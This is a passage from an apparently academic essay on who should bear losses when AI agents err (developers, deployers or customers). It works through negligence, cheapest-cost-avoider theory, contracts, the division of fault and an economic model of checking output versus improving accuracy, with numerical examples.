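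When Ramakrishnan discusses customer service, he still focuses mainly on the developer. In his example, a small business uses a model that malfunctions and makes an offer, and a customer accepts it, relies on it and loses money. He thinks neither contract law nor agency law seems to hold the business liable, and he sees a plausible case for letting the customer sue a careless developer instead. Such lawsuits would do little to make the business supervise its agent.

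### Adjusting existing law instead of replacing it

Herbosch argues that negligence law can handle AI agents with some adjustments. Many scholars think it doesn't work for unpredictable systems, because a company counts as careless only if it could have foreseen the harm. Herbosch replies that the company only has to foresee the category of harm. An airline can foresee that some customers will get wrong answers about fares, even if it cannot know which ones.

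Herbosch rejects strict liability for deployers as too inflexible. He would have courts consider whether the company could reasonably rely on this agent for this task, and whether it supervised the agent diligently. Courts should expect more of a company that knew more about the agent's limits, and a well-informed company using a simple agent would face something close to strict liability. A shop that receives monthly error reports on a refund chatbot seems to fit that description, so his negligence rule could be quite demanding for support desks.

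Besides probabilistic causation, his proposed adjustments include requiring performance logs as part of the duty of care and, as the European Union once proposed, moving some of the burden of proof to the defendant. He thinks developers, by contrast, should generally be strictly liable, except for harm that follows from a deployer's informed choice and for products with large benefits to outsiders.

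Herbosch also worries that the Hand formula limits how much care courts can demand of deployers. Where oversight is very expensive, due care may require little, and victims bear most of the harm. In the support-agent example this limit is appropriate, because spending more on review would waste money. It is a bigger problem when a company could avoid the harm by not using the agent for that task or by inventing a cheaper safeguard, because a negligence court is unlikely to hold it liable for failing to do either.

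Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly for leaving the law alone. He says that general rules on fraud, contracts and accidental harm have worked for new technologies before, and that laws written early for a particular technology tend to entrench large companies and go out of date. His argument is a reason to be wary of detailed AI statutes, but it does little to settle the choice between strict liability and negligence, since both are long-standing general rules.

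Courts will probably choose negligence in any case. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) that judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under current law. He still expects negligence to push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. His comments were about AI makers, but Herbosch describes deployers as already subject only to negligence, and a court in Hangzhou, China, has judged a chatbot's provider by the care it took.

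### What due care means for an agent

In the support-agent example, the court has a precise standard that real courts lack. Calo notes that norms of reasonable care for AI are still emerging.

Accuracy has no single measure, which is part of the difficulty. Herbosch points out that false alarms and missed problems can differ greatly in importance, and that the right balance between them depends on the task. A refund agent that wrongly rejects valid claims costs customers money, while one that wrongly approves invalid claims mostly costs the shop. Two agents could therefore both be 99% accurate but do very different amounts of harm to customers. Human staff are a natural first benchmark, but Herbosch doubts that matching them will remain enough as AI improves.

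Human oversight is also hard to specify. People are bad at staying alert through long runs of routine cases, and they start to ignore warnings they must constantly override. Herbosch would somewhat relax the standard for people doing this work. If a court instead required a person to approve every answer, a company might comply by using tired reviewers who approve nearly everything.

Ramakrishnan observes, however, that courts already judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and overall fatality rates, and employers by accident rates and staff training. They do this without knowing what a driver or an employee was thinking. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose treating an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how carefully people built and ran it. For a support agent, a court might look at whether the deployer capped the agent's refunds or passed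 unusual requests to staff. This evidence is fairly easy to obtain, but the court would still have to decide how much protection was enough.

### When companies have to guess the standard

Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that uncertainty about what counts as due care can lead companies to take too much care or too little. A company may take too much because extra care lowers its chance of losing in court, or too little because it may escape liability even if it was careless.

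Suppose a deployer that tests and monitors still sees a 30% chance that a court will call it careless and make it pay the whole remaining loss. Its expected cost is $550,000 plus 30% of $600,000, or $730,000. An extra check on large refund promises would cost $100,000 and prevent only $60,000 of harm. But the deployer will still pay for the check if it cuts the chance of losing in court to 5%, because the deployer's expected cost would then fall to $677,000.

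Now suppose judgments are so unpredictable that the deployer has a 50% chance of losing if it only tests and a 45% chance if it also monitors. Its expected cost is $800,000 with testing alone and $820,000 with both. The deployer drops monitoring to save $20,000, and the harm to customers rises by $400,000.

When the standard of care is only slightly uncertain, companies are generally more likely to take too much care than too little, because a little more care makes them much less likely to be found negligent. When the standard is very uncertain, they tend to take too little. Few cases have been decided, so deployers of support agents are probably closer to the second situation today, and they may move towards the first as rulings accumulate.

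Under Grady and Kahan's limit on damages, a careless deployer would pay only for the errors that the extra check would have caught. A 30% risk of liability would then cost it $18,000, so it would not spend $100,000 to avoid that risk. The limit protects companies from a court that demands too much, but it also makes them more likely to skip precautions that are worth their cost. A 50% chance of paying $400,000 for failing to monitor has an expected cost of $200,000, which is less than the $250,000 that monitoring costs.

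Ramakrishnan accepts that mistaken judgments and pressure to settle can make even a negligence rule too strict. He suggests that judges should often dismiss doubtful claims before they reach a jury. This would reduce wasteful precautions, but a judge who dismissed claims too readily would also remove companies' reason to take useful ones.

### Letting an obvious failure count as evidence

Even with a clear standard, a customer may be unable to show what the deployer did wrong. The company holds the test records and logs, and some precautions leave no trace that a court could examine. No customer will hire an expert over a $200 refund, and independent experts are also scarce. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent specialists in advanced AI once worked for the leading developers, still have friends or shares there, or depend on those companies for access to their models.

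He proposes a malfunction rule to deal with this. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could treat that as enough evidence of carelessness to find against the developer, without expert testimony or internal documents. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. The idea extends an old doctrine, res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from the kind of accident that does not usually happen without it. Lior gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data.

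The rule could apply to deployers in the same way, but it works only for failures that are strong evidence of carelessness. Suppose three out of four deployers test and monitor their agents, while the fourth only tests. If each careful deployer's agents make 3,000 harmful errors a year and the careless deployer's make 5,000, an ordinary wrong answer has only a 36% chance of coming from the careless deployer. A blatant failure, such as charging a customer forty times for one order, might be twenty times as common without monitoring. The chance would then be 87%, and it would be reasonable to infer carelessness.

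The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on how courts define a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions, including conduct that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, conduct that violates clear expectations of safety, and conduct that contradicts the developer's specific intentions. The last could cover almost every error a support agent makes, since any answer that misstates the refund policy contradicts what the shop intended. If courts combined this definition with the stronger version of the rule, a deployer with poor records would in effect be strictly liable.

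A deployer with good records could still escape liability, which gives it a reason to document its testing and monitoring. That would help with another problem Ramakrishnan identifies, which is that companies sometimes avoid investigating risks because the results could later show a court that they knew about the danger. Companies would have much less reason to stay ignorant if those without records had to pay for every obvious failure.

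Making claims easier to prove can weaken deterrence, because claimants who must prove carelessness uncover internal documents, and the resulting publicity can deter companies more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan still favours the malfunction rule, partly because he thinks it unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. For support agents, little deterrence would be lost anyway, since hardly anyone would investigate a company's testing programme over a single refund.

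## The case for putting the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

Besides the deployer, whose precautions are the only ones considered so far, the developer can prevent errors by improving the model, and customers can do so by double-checking what the agent tells them. If either could have prevented a loss for less than the deployer could, making the deployer pay may mean that nobody takes the cheapest precaution.

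In 1970, Calabresi proposed putting the loss on the cheapest cost avoider. To identify that party, he imagined that the law places the cost of an accident on someone at random, who can then pay others to change their behaviour. The cheapest cost avoider is whoever it would be most worthwhile to pay. If a shop's customers bore the cost of its agent's wrong answers about refunds and could act together, they would probably get more for their money by paying the shop to test the agent than by paying one another to check its answers.

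### A test that courts could apply

*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), by Calabresi and Hirschoff, turned this idea into a legal test. The court decides only which party was in the best position to weigh the cost of a precaution against its benefit and act on the result. It does not do the weighing itself, as it would under the Hand formula. The party in the best position bears the loss, whether or not preventing it would have been worthwhile, so a deployer in that position is strictly liable, while a customer in that position receives nothing.

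Calabresi and Hirschoff think a court can usually decide who should bear a loss more easily by looking at who knew more about the risks and alternatives than by estimating costs. With a customer support agent, the court would only have to notice that the deployer, unlike its customers, has the conversation logs and can change the agent.

The party that knows about a risk may not be the one that can act on it. A developer may know which kinds of questions its model tends to get wrong, while only the deployer can send those questions to staff. The court then has to weigh the developer's knowledge against the deployer's ability to act.

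The test can also favour someone who behaved carelessly. If a factory worker misuses a machine, the employer may still be the right party to pay, because the employer knows that workers are sometimes careless and can buy a machine that is harder to misuse. A baseball fan who sits where there is no protective net may be the best judge of whether the seat is worth the risk, so the loss may fall on him even if the ball that hits him was thrown carelessly.

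### What customers can do for themselves

Suppose a customer needs six minutes to check an answer against the shop's written policy and values that time at $15 an hour, so each check costs $1.50. If the deployer tests and monitors the agent, the expected loss is only 60 cents per question, and checking isn't worthwhile. If the deployer took no care, the expected loss would be $2 and checking would be worthwhile, but it would still be more expensive than having the deployer test and monitor, which brings the total cost of care and errors to $1.15 per question.

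A rule that punishes customers for failing to check could therefore weaken the company's incentive to prevent accidents. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a $100 accident that a company could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, a careless victim recovers nothing. The company can then skip the $5 precaution, because the victim will either spend the $50 or lose in court. If the victim spends the $50, preventing the accident costs $45 more than necessary. On the support desk, the deployer could drop testing and monitoring and leave customers to spend $1.5 million a year on checking.

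The customer is better placed to prevent a loss when the stakes are unusually high. At the same error rate, someone about to spend $2,000 based on an answer faces an expected loss of $6, so a $1.50 check is sensible. The customer also knows what is at stake, while the shop usually does not. Calabresi and Hirschoff make a similar point about a concert violinist who crushes his hand while working in a foundry. Workers' compensation pays him what an ordinary foundry worker would get, which they find defensible because he was the best judge of what his hand was worth. Limiting claims for exceptional losses would likewise give customers with a lot at stake a reason to check the answer or tell the shop about the stakes.

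A warning that the agent can make mistakes does not necessarily make the customer the cheapest cost avoider. Calabresi and Hirschoff consider a drug that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning does little for users who cannot tell whether they are at risk, or who have no good alternative to the drug. The manufacturer could look for a safer drug or a test that identifies the people at risk, so it remains the better party to bear the loss. A general notice under a chat window has the same weakness, since it doesn't help the customer tell wrong answers from right ones. A warning on a specific doubtful answer, with a quick way to reach an employee, shows the customer which answer to question and gives them an alternative to relying on it.

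### Four failures

The table sets out what each party could have done about four common kinds of failure and roughly what it would have cost.

| Failure | Developer | Deployer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a refund policy | Train the model to keep to the text it is given: expensive, but one fix serves every deployer | Supply the policy and check answers against it: moderate | Look up the policy after every answer: expensive in total |
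| The deployer supplies an outdated policy page | Has no way of knowing that the policy changed | Update the page: very cheap | Often has no other source to check |
| The agent has refund powers it does not need | Supply agents with narrow permissions by default: cheap | Switch the power off: almost free | Cannot see or change the permissions |
| A customer manipulates the agent | Train the model to resist: expensive and never complete | Cap refunds and send unusual requests to staff: cheap | Refrain from doing it: free |

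The invented policy is the hardest case, because the developer's costs are high in total but low per deployer. Suppose better training costs $10 million and halves the number of invented answers for 1,000 deployers. If each deployer would have to spend $50,000 on its own checks to get the same improvement, together they would spend $50 million, five times as much as the developer. This supports Herbosch's view that the developer is generally the cheapest cost avoider, but who could have prevented a particular error most cheaply depends on what the deployer did. If the shop supplied its policy and the model still invented one, the developer was better placed to prevent the error. If the shop never supplied the policy, it could have prevented the error at almost no cost by doing so.

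The deployer is responsible for an outdated page under almost any version of the test, because only the shop knows that its policy has changed. It is still responsible even if its staff have a sensible routine for updating the page and missed this change.

The deployer can also most cheaply prevent losses from refund powers an agent doesn't need, because it knows what it wants the agent to do. If an agent meant only for tracking orders gives away the shop's money, the shop bears the loss, so it has a reason to prevent this even without a liability rule. Liability law matters when customers lose money instead, for example because the agent sends a refund to the wrong account. Developers could help small shops by turning such powers off by default.

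A customer who tricks the agent into promising an undeserved $500 refund should not be able to enforce the promise, because that customer could have avoided the problem at no cost. If the trick harms someone else, say by cancelling another customer's order, the shop should bear the loss. The culprit may be impossible to find, and the shop is far better placed than the victim to prevent the harm. Courts would also have to keep the exception for customers who trick the agent narrow. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that manufacturers can foresee many of the uses they forbid, and a shop can certainly foresee customers who word questions badly or keep pressing for a better answer.

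### Moving the loss by contract

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the cheapest solution whichever of them the law holds liable. Suppose a fault in the model causes $300,000 of customer losses a year. The developer could fix it for $100,000, and the deployer could catch the same errors for $200,000. If the deployer is liable, it can pay the developer $150,000 for the fix, which leaves both companies $50,000 better off than if the deployer had caught the errors itself. If the developer is liable, it fixes the fault at its own expense. The developer fixes the model in both cases, and the liability rule only affects how much each company pays.

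A deployer can ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, instead of buying a particular fix. An indemnity for policies the agent invents would give the developer a reason to prevent them. An indemnity for every error would be a mistake, because the deployer would then lose nothing by leaving its policy page out of date.

Standard software contracts are much less generous. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay in favour of settling AI losses by contract, says software is generally sold "as-is", with long disclaimers that customers have little power to negotiate. It adds that cloud companies routinely indemnify low-risk uses of their services, and suggests that AI companies could offer a florist better terms than a hospital. This is a commentator's account of normal practice rather than a count of contracts, but it suggests that vendors are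 most willing to accept liability for the uses that carry the least risk.

Caps on liability can also prevent a worthwhile fix. Suppose the developer promises to cover losses from invented policies, but only up to the $80,000 a year that the deployer pays in fees. If the fault causes $300,000 of losses, a $100,000 fix would save the developer at most $80,000, so the indemnity alone gives it too little incentive to make the fix. The deployer could still pay extra or threaten to switch to another model, which might work for a large airline but probably not for a small shop on standard terms.

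Vendors and deployers are already negotiating over who is responsible, but their agreements do not bind consumers or regulators, according to an analysis by lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The lawyers add that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. This helps incentives, because the customer can claim from the deployer, and the deployer and its vendor can then divide the cost as they agreed.

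Coase's argument works much less well between the shop and its customers, because customers don't negotiate over a chatbot's error rate before buying shoes. If the shop's terms say that customers rely on the agent at their own risk, most will accept the terms without reading them, and the loss will fall on people who can do little to prevent it.

Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss a similar problem among nineteenth-century railway brakemen, who bore the risk of working on trains without standard safety equipment. The railways probably understood the danger better than the men did, so wages may not have reflected it as they would in theory. If the railways had been liable unless a worker agreed to release them, they would have had to raise the subject and offer something in return. Making the deployer liable by default has the same advantage, provided that courts don't treat a line in the small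 print as real agreement.

### When holding the deployer liable is enough

A developer that disclaims all liability may still have good reason to improve its AI model. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied products such as guns and lawnmowers, whose users can injure other people. In their economic model, the buyer can use the product more carefully and the maker can build it more safely. They found that holding only the buyer liable gives the best result if buyers can pay for the harm they cause and can see how safe the product is before buying it.

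Buyers who have to pay for accidents take proper care. They also pay more for a safer product, so makers compete to offer one, and they buy a product only if its benefits exceed its full cost. If the buyer is a deployer and the people at risk are its customers, a model that saves the deployer $300,000 in damages is worth up to $300,000 more to it. The developer can charge up to that much more for the model, even if it isn't liable to anyone.

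It is less certain that deployers can judge how reliable a model is before they buy it. A large company can run a model several times on thousands of its own past questions and compare it with competing models, but a small shop may have only the vendor's sales material. The developer's next update may also make the large company's results out of date, whereas a lawnmower changes little after it is sold.

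If buyers cannot pay in full, Hay and Spier would hold them liable for as much as they can afford and make the manufacturer cover the rest. Buyers still take too little care under this rule, but the manufacturer has the right incentive to improve the product, and the product's price reflects the harm.

Making the manufacturer cover harm that buyers can't pay for can drive away harmless buyers and leave only the dangerous ones. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make, and no buyer can pay for any harm. Ninety-nine per cent of buyers are harmless and value the product at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. If the manufacturer is not liable, it charges $10 and everyone buys. If it has to cover the harm, which averages $3 per buyer, it must charge $13. The harmless buyers then leave, and the price rises to $310, which the dangerous buyers still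 pay.

If a developer with backup liability charged every deployer the same price, careful deployers could end up paying for the errors of careless ones, and some could stop using the model. But a developer that hosts its model can often see what each deployer uses it for, and could charge more for riskier uses. That makes some backup liability more practical for these developers than for lawnmower makers, who usually lose contact with the product after selling it.

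### Dividing the loss

Many failures have more than one cause. For example, a developer's model might invent a refund deadline, and the shop that deployed it might ignore two complaints. Under joint and several liability, the customer can recover the full compensation from either company if both were at fault, and the one that pays can usually seek a contribution from the other. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share. Colorado has chosen to divide liability by relative fault for some discrimination claims against developers and deployers.

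Splitting the loss can weaken both parties' incentives. Monitoring costs the deployer $250,000 and prevents $400,000 of harm, so it pays for itself only if the deployer bears more than 62.5% of that harm. If courts always divided the loss equally, monitoring would save the deployer only $200,000, so the deployer would stop doing it. The developer would bear the other $200,000, but it may have no access to the shop's conversations. The two companies could fix this with a contract in which the developer helps pay for monitoring, as long as each trusted the other to keep its promises.

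Calabresi and Hirschoff would generally let an injured outsider recover from either the maker or the user of a product, and let that defendant recover the money from the cheapest cost avoider. This works well for support agents because a deployer facing thousands of $200 claims can investigate whether the model or the policy page was to blame, which a single customer cannot do, and can combine its losses into one large claim against the developer.

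Courts in most American states reduce customers' compensation when they share the blame, and some refuse it altogether above a certain level of fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on how this might work in AI cases, with 199 American participants acting as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. They first divided fault among the victim, the company that supplied the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

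About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. The law would often hold the supplier responsible for its system, but participants did not always reassign the system's share of the blame to the supplier. In the manuscript case, three participants started with the same division of fault and ended with different ones.

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Supplier | User | AI system |
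|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First participant, afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second participant, afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third participant, afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first participant gave the whole 15% to the supplier. The second scaled up the other parties' shares in proportion, and the third shifted blame towards the victim and the user. Nguyen and colleagues found that some of the system's blame moved to the victim or user in 73% of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI. That includes judgments that, like the second participant's, only scaled up the other shares. When the researchers allowed for this, the figure fell to 27%.

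The lower figure seems the better measure of a real shift in blame. On that measure, participants moved extra blame to the victim in only 13 of the 389 judgments in the whole analysis. None of the cases involved a customer-service agent, and the participants did not deliberate as a jury. Still, a few percentage points could matter to a deployer that is close to the point where monitoring costs more than it saves.

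In the last stage, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change what is paid, such as joint and several liability or a bar on compensation for victims who are half to blame. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold afterwards, nine of them in the victim's favour. They conclude that lawmakers could make careless suppliers and users of AI jointly liable without tempting many jurors to invent fault. However, their estimates are imprecise. The effect of a rule that makes a defendant with most of the fault pay everything could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 15 percentage points. Joint liability would also not help victims when the blame moves only to them, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments on the broader measure.

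### Knowing in advance who will pay

Liability can influence a party's behavior only if that party has some idea beforehand that it will have to pay. If courts decide case by case who could have prevented the loss most cheaply, the developer, the deployer and the customer may each expect someone else to pay.

*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) models two strangers who can each prevent an accident alone, and who each know only their own cost of doing so. Suppose the accident is a $200 error, and each party's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $200. After an error, the court learns both costs and makes the party with the lower cost pay. A party that does nothing therefore escapes liability if the other party prevents the error or turns out to have had the lower cost. As a result, each party takes precautions only if they cost less than about $76.

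Their model gives the following results for these figures.

| Who pays for an error | How often errors occur | Average cost of precautions and errors |
|---|---|---|
| The party the court finds had the lower cost | 38% | $106 |
| Both parties, half each | 44% | $111 |
| The same party every time | Never | $100 |

Ideally, the party with the lower cost would always act, and the average cost would be $67. But the parties cannot achieve this without knowing each other's costs, and a court that decides afterwards whose cost was lower does slightly worse than a rule that always picks the same party. The fixed rule does even better if it picks the party whose costs are usually lower. If one party's costs never exceed $100, making that party pay every time lowers the average to $50.

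Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer fines for failing to take care, because a party cannot avoid a fine by hoping someone else will prevent the accident. They also note that contracting parties will probably learn each other's costs, so the problem should be less serious between developer and deployer than between deployer and customer.

The economist Mario Rizzo made a broader objection in 1980. *The Economics of Strict Liability* reports that he thought accident law could not achieve efficiency while technology keeps changing, and that he therefore preferred strict liability to negligence. Under strict liability, courts at least don't have to work out who could have prevented the loss more cheaply. His concern applies well to AI agents, because a new model can change within months whether the developer or the deployer can fix a problem more cheaply.

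Calabresi and Hirschoff accept much of this. They note that case-by-case decisions are expensive and tend to focus on what was unusual about an accident rather than its recurring causes. They would instead choose the cheapest cost avoider for a whole category of accidents and allow exceptions only when they are worth the trouble. Companies that use explosives, for instance, pay for almost all the damage from their blasting. A few victims may have been better placed to avoid the harm, but some judges have refused to look for them because the search would cost more than it was worth.

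For a support desk, the category rule would make the deployer pay the customer. The deployer is clearly the cheapest cost avoider for losses caused by outdated pages or by giving the agent powers it doesn't need. It can also bargain with the developer over policies the agent invents, which the customer cannot do. An exception for deliberate manipulation by customers is justified because such manipulation is common enough and usually clear enough from the chat record. An exception for customers who should have double-checked an answer would lead to disputes over almost every $200 claim.

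## A model of who checks the output and who improves the system

Holding the deployer liable gives a developer a reason to improve its AI system only if deployers can see the improvement and will pay more for it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents an economic model of the case where deployers cannot see it. The developer can make the system more accurate, and the deployer, called the operator in the paper, can check the output before acting on it. In this model, the liability rule that gets the deployer to check does not get the developer to invest in accuracy.

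### The set-up

De Chiara and colleagues have experts such as doctors, lawyers and architects in mind. Suppose an architecture firm can build a proven design, which brings no extra profit and harms nobody, or a new one, which is worth V to the firm. With probability q, the new design is unsound, in which case building it causes harm H to other people and costs the firm d in lost reputation.

Before choosing, the firm can buy an AI system that recommends for or against the new design. The system's accuracy, p, is the probability that its recommendation rests on sound information and is right. Otherwise the system hallucinates, giving a confident but baseless answer that is right half the time by luck. A system with an accuracy of 0.5 is therefore right 75% of the time.

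Everyone knows the technology's current baseline accuracy. The developer can pay to raise its system above that baseline, but the deployer sees neither the spending nor the result. The deployer can pay k to check a recommendation, and the check exposes a hallucination with probability m. If it does, the deployer learns that the recommendation is worthless but not whether the design is sound, so it goes back to the proven design.

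In the numerical example, V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. A sound new design gains 4. An unsound one loses 20, which is the 4 the firm earns minus 20 of harm and 4 of lost reputation. Building new designs without advice would lose 3.2 on average, so the firm should build one only if the system recommends it.

### When a check is worth its cost

The table follows 1,000 such decisions at two levels of accuracy. The firm checks only recommendations to build.

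| Per 1,000 decisions | Accuracy 0.5, no checks | Accuracy 0.5, checks | Accuracy 0.9, no checks | Accuracy 0.9, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound new designs built | 525 | 385 | 665 | 637 |
| Unsound new designs built | 75 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| Cost of checks | 0 | 120 | 0 | 136 |
| Total gain | 600 | 1,120 | 2,360 | 2,352 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, checking stops 60 unsound designs, which saves 1,200. It also makes the firm abandon 140 sound designs that the system had recommended by luck, which loses 560, and the checks cost 120, so the firm gains 520 overall by checking. At 0.9, checking stops only 12 unsound designs, which saves 240, while the abandoned designs and the checks cost 248, so the firm does slightly better by trusting the system.

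A deployer that pays for the harm bears every cost in the table, so it checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. With L standing for the average loss of 3.2 from building without advice, the formulas give the range of accuracy in which it does so:

- lower limit: [(1 − m)L + k] ÷ [(1 − m)L + k + 2(1 − q)(V − k)] = 0.84 ÷ 6.16, or about 0.14
- upper limit: [mL − k] ÷ [mL − k + 2(1 − q)k] = 2.36 ÷ 2.64, or about 0.89

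When the system's quality is below 0.14, it isn't worth using, even with checks. Above 0.89, the deployer follows it without checking, because checks would cost more than they save. Harm therefore jumps at 0.89, from about 3 unsound designs per 1,000 to about 16, even though the system is slightly better.

The upper limit also depends heavily on how much harm an unsound design does. If that harm were 200 instead of 20, checking would remain worthwhile up to an accuracy of about 0.99.

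### Why hidden improvements need a liable developer

When the deployer is liable, the developer gains nothing by spending on accuracy. The deployer cannot see the improvement, so it pays a price based on the accuracy it expects, and the developer keeps more of that price by spending nothing. The deployer foresees this and pays only for baseline accuracy, and the developer provides no more than that.

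A liable developer pays 20 each time a deployer follows a recommendation to build an unsound design. Without checks, this happens with probability q(1 − p) ÷ 2, because the design must be unsound (q), the system must hallucinate (1 − p) and the coin must land on "build" (½). Raising accuracy by one percentage point therefore saves the developer 0.03 per decision in expected damages. The developer keeps investing until another point would cost more than it saves.

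In the example, raising accuracy by Δp costs 10[Δp(1 + p₀)]² ÷ 2, where p₀ is the baseline, so improvements become more expensive as the technology advances. Setting the cost of a little more accuracy equal to the damages it saves gives

Δp = 3 ÷ [10(1 + p₀)²].

If the system's baseline accuracy is 0.5, the developer raises it by 0.133 to 0.633. If the baseline is 0.9, the developer raises it by 0.083 to 0.983. In both cases the developer still invests less than the ideal amount, because a more accurate system also gives the deployer more sound designs, and the developer cannot charge for an improvement that nobody sees.

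The deployer stops checking when the developer pays for the harm. If the design is unsound, the deployer loses only 4 in reputation, which equals what it earns by building. Following the system therefore never leaves it with a net loss, so it will not spend even 0.2 on a check.

### How the better rule changes

These choices determine the chance of harm under each rule. From a baseline of 0.5, a liable deployer checks the output but misses one hallucination in five, so the chance of harm is 0.3 × 0.5 × ½ × 0.2, or 1.5%. With a liable developer, it is 0.3 × 0.367 × ½, or 5.5%. From a baseline of 0.9, nobody checks under either rule, so the chance is 0.3 × 0.1 × ½, or 1.5%, with a liable deployer and 0.3 × 0.017 × ½, or 0.25%, with a liable developer.

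| Baseline | Who is liable | Final accuracy | Checks? | Unsound designs built per 1,000 | Total gain per 1,000, after investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Deployer | 0.50 | Yes | 15 | 1,120 |
| 0.5 | Developer | 0.63 | No | 55 | 987 |
| 0.9 | Deployer | 0.90 | No | 15 | 2,360 |
| 0.9 | Developer | 0.98 | No | 2.5 | 2,601 |

De Chiara and colleagues prove a general version of this. Deployer liability can be the better rule only where it leads to worthwhile checking, which in the example means a baseline between 0.14 and 0.89. Developer liability becomes the better rule at some baseline below 0.89 and remains better at all higher baselines. They conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves. While systems are mediocre, the law should encourage people to check them, and once checking is no longer worthwhile, it should encourage developers to improve them further.

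With these parameters, the total gain is equal under the two rules at a baseline of about 0.65. At 0.8, deployers build 6 unsound designs per 1,000 when they are liable and 16 when the developer is liable, yet the total gain is 2,044 under deployer liability and 2,189 under developer liability. Deployer liability produces the smaller gain because of the cost of checking and the sound designs that checks reject. Between roughly 0.65 and 0.89, deployer liability prevents more harm but developer liability is better overall. A lawmaker who wanted the fewest accidents would therefore switch to developer liability at a baseline of about 0.89, rather than at the 0.65 that maximizes total gain.

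These numbers come from an invented example, so they aren't thresholds for real systems, and the baseline accuracy isn't a benchmark score.

### When the deployer's reputation is at stake

In the example, the deployer doesn't check under developer liability partly because it has so little of its own to lose. If it lost 20 in reputation from an unsound design instead of 4, it would check even when the developer paid for the harm, but over the wrong range of accuracy: between about 0.10 and 0.83, whereas a liable deployer would check between 0.25 and 0.96. At an accuracy of 0.15, it would use and check a system that it ought not to use at all, and at 0.9 it would trust a system that it ought to check.

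Reputation can also make a deployer too cautious. If checking is only moderately effective, a deployer that doesn't pay for the harm may know that it won't check the output. It may then refuse to use the system in order to protect its reputation, even though the system would have been worth using with checks.

Better checking by the deployer can lead the developer to build a worse system. If a liable developer expects the deployer to catch 80% of hallucinations, each improvement saves it only a fifth as much in damages as it would if the deployer caught none, so it invests less. De Chiara and colleagues show that making the deployer better at checking can move the developer from the higher level of investment to the lower one, even when the higher one would be better for everybody.

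### Making the loss depend on whether the deployer checked

A compromise is to hold the deployer liable unless it checked the output, in which case the developer pays. De Chiara and colleagues call this conditional liability, and it resembles a negligence rule for deployers. It works well under some conditions. When accuracy starts at 0.5, the deployer checks, and the developer raises accuracy slightly, to 0.527, because it pays for the hallucinations that the checks miss. The firm builds 14 unsound designs per 1,000, and the total gain is 1,194, better than under either of the simpler rules.

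The rule also causes too much checking, since a check now protects the deployer from liability as well as giving it information. In the example, the deployer keeps checking until accuracy reaches about 0.93 instead of 0.89. Above that level, it prefers to skip the check and risk liability, so the developer has no liability and no reason to invest. Developer liability is then better, as before.

The results are much worse if a court can establish that a check took place but not its result. A deployer with little reputation to lose will then pay for the check, ignore the result and build anyway. In the example, this is profitable up to an accuracy of about 0.95. From a baseline of 0.5, the firm builds 55 unsound designs per 1,000, the same as under plain developer liability, and wastes about 125 on checks it ignores.

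If a company uses an agent to handle refunds, a log entry reading "approved by staff" should not be enough to shift the loss. The record would have to show what the reviewer saw and whether the company acted on it. De Chiara and colleagues accept that such evidence may be unavailable or too expensive to litigate over, and that plain deployer liability still has some appeal in those cases.

### Splitting the loss

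Splitting the loss weakens both parties' incentives in this model too. De Chiara and colleagues say the best split depends on whether checking or investment matters more, but their example shows that an even split can turn out badly.

If the developer and the deployer each pay for half the harm, the deployer never checks, however accurate the system is, because half the harm is not quite enough to make checking worthwhile. The developer invests half as much as it would if it were fully liable, and accuracy rises only from a baseline of 0.5 to 0.567. The firm builds 65 unsound designs per 1,000, more than if either party were fully liable, and the total gain of 843 is lower than in either of those cases.

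From that baseline, the deployer starts checking the output only when its share of liability approaches 60%. If the deployer bears 80% and the developer 20%, the deployer checks, the developer improves the system very slightly, and the total gain is 1,136, just above the 1,120 from full deployer liability.

### If buyers can see how accurate a system is

The case for developer liability depends on deployers being unable to see how accurate a system is before they buy it. When they can see this, De Chiara and colleagues find that making only the deployer liable gives the best result both in checking the output and in improving the system, for much the same reason as in Hay and Spier's model.

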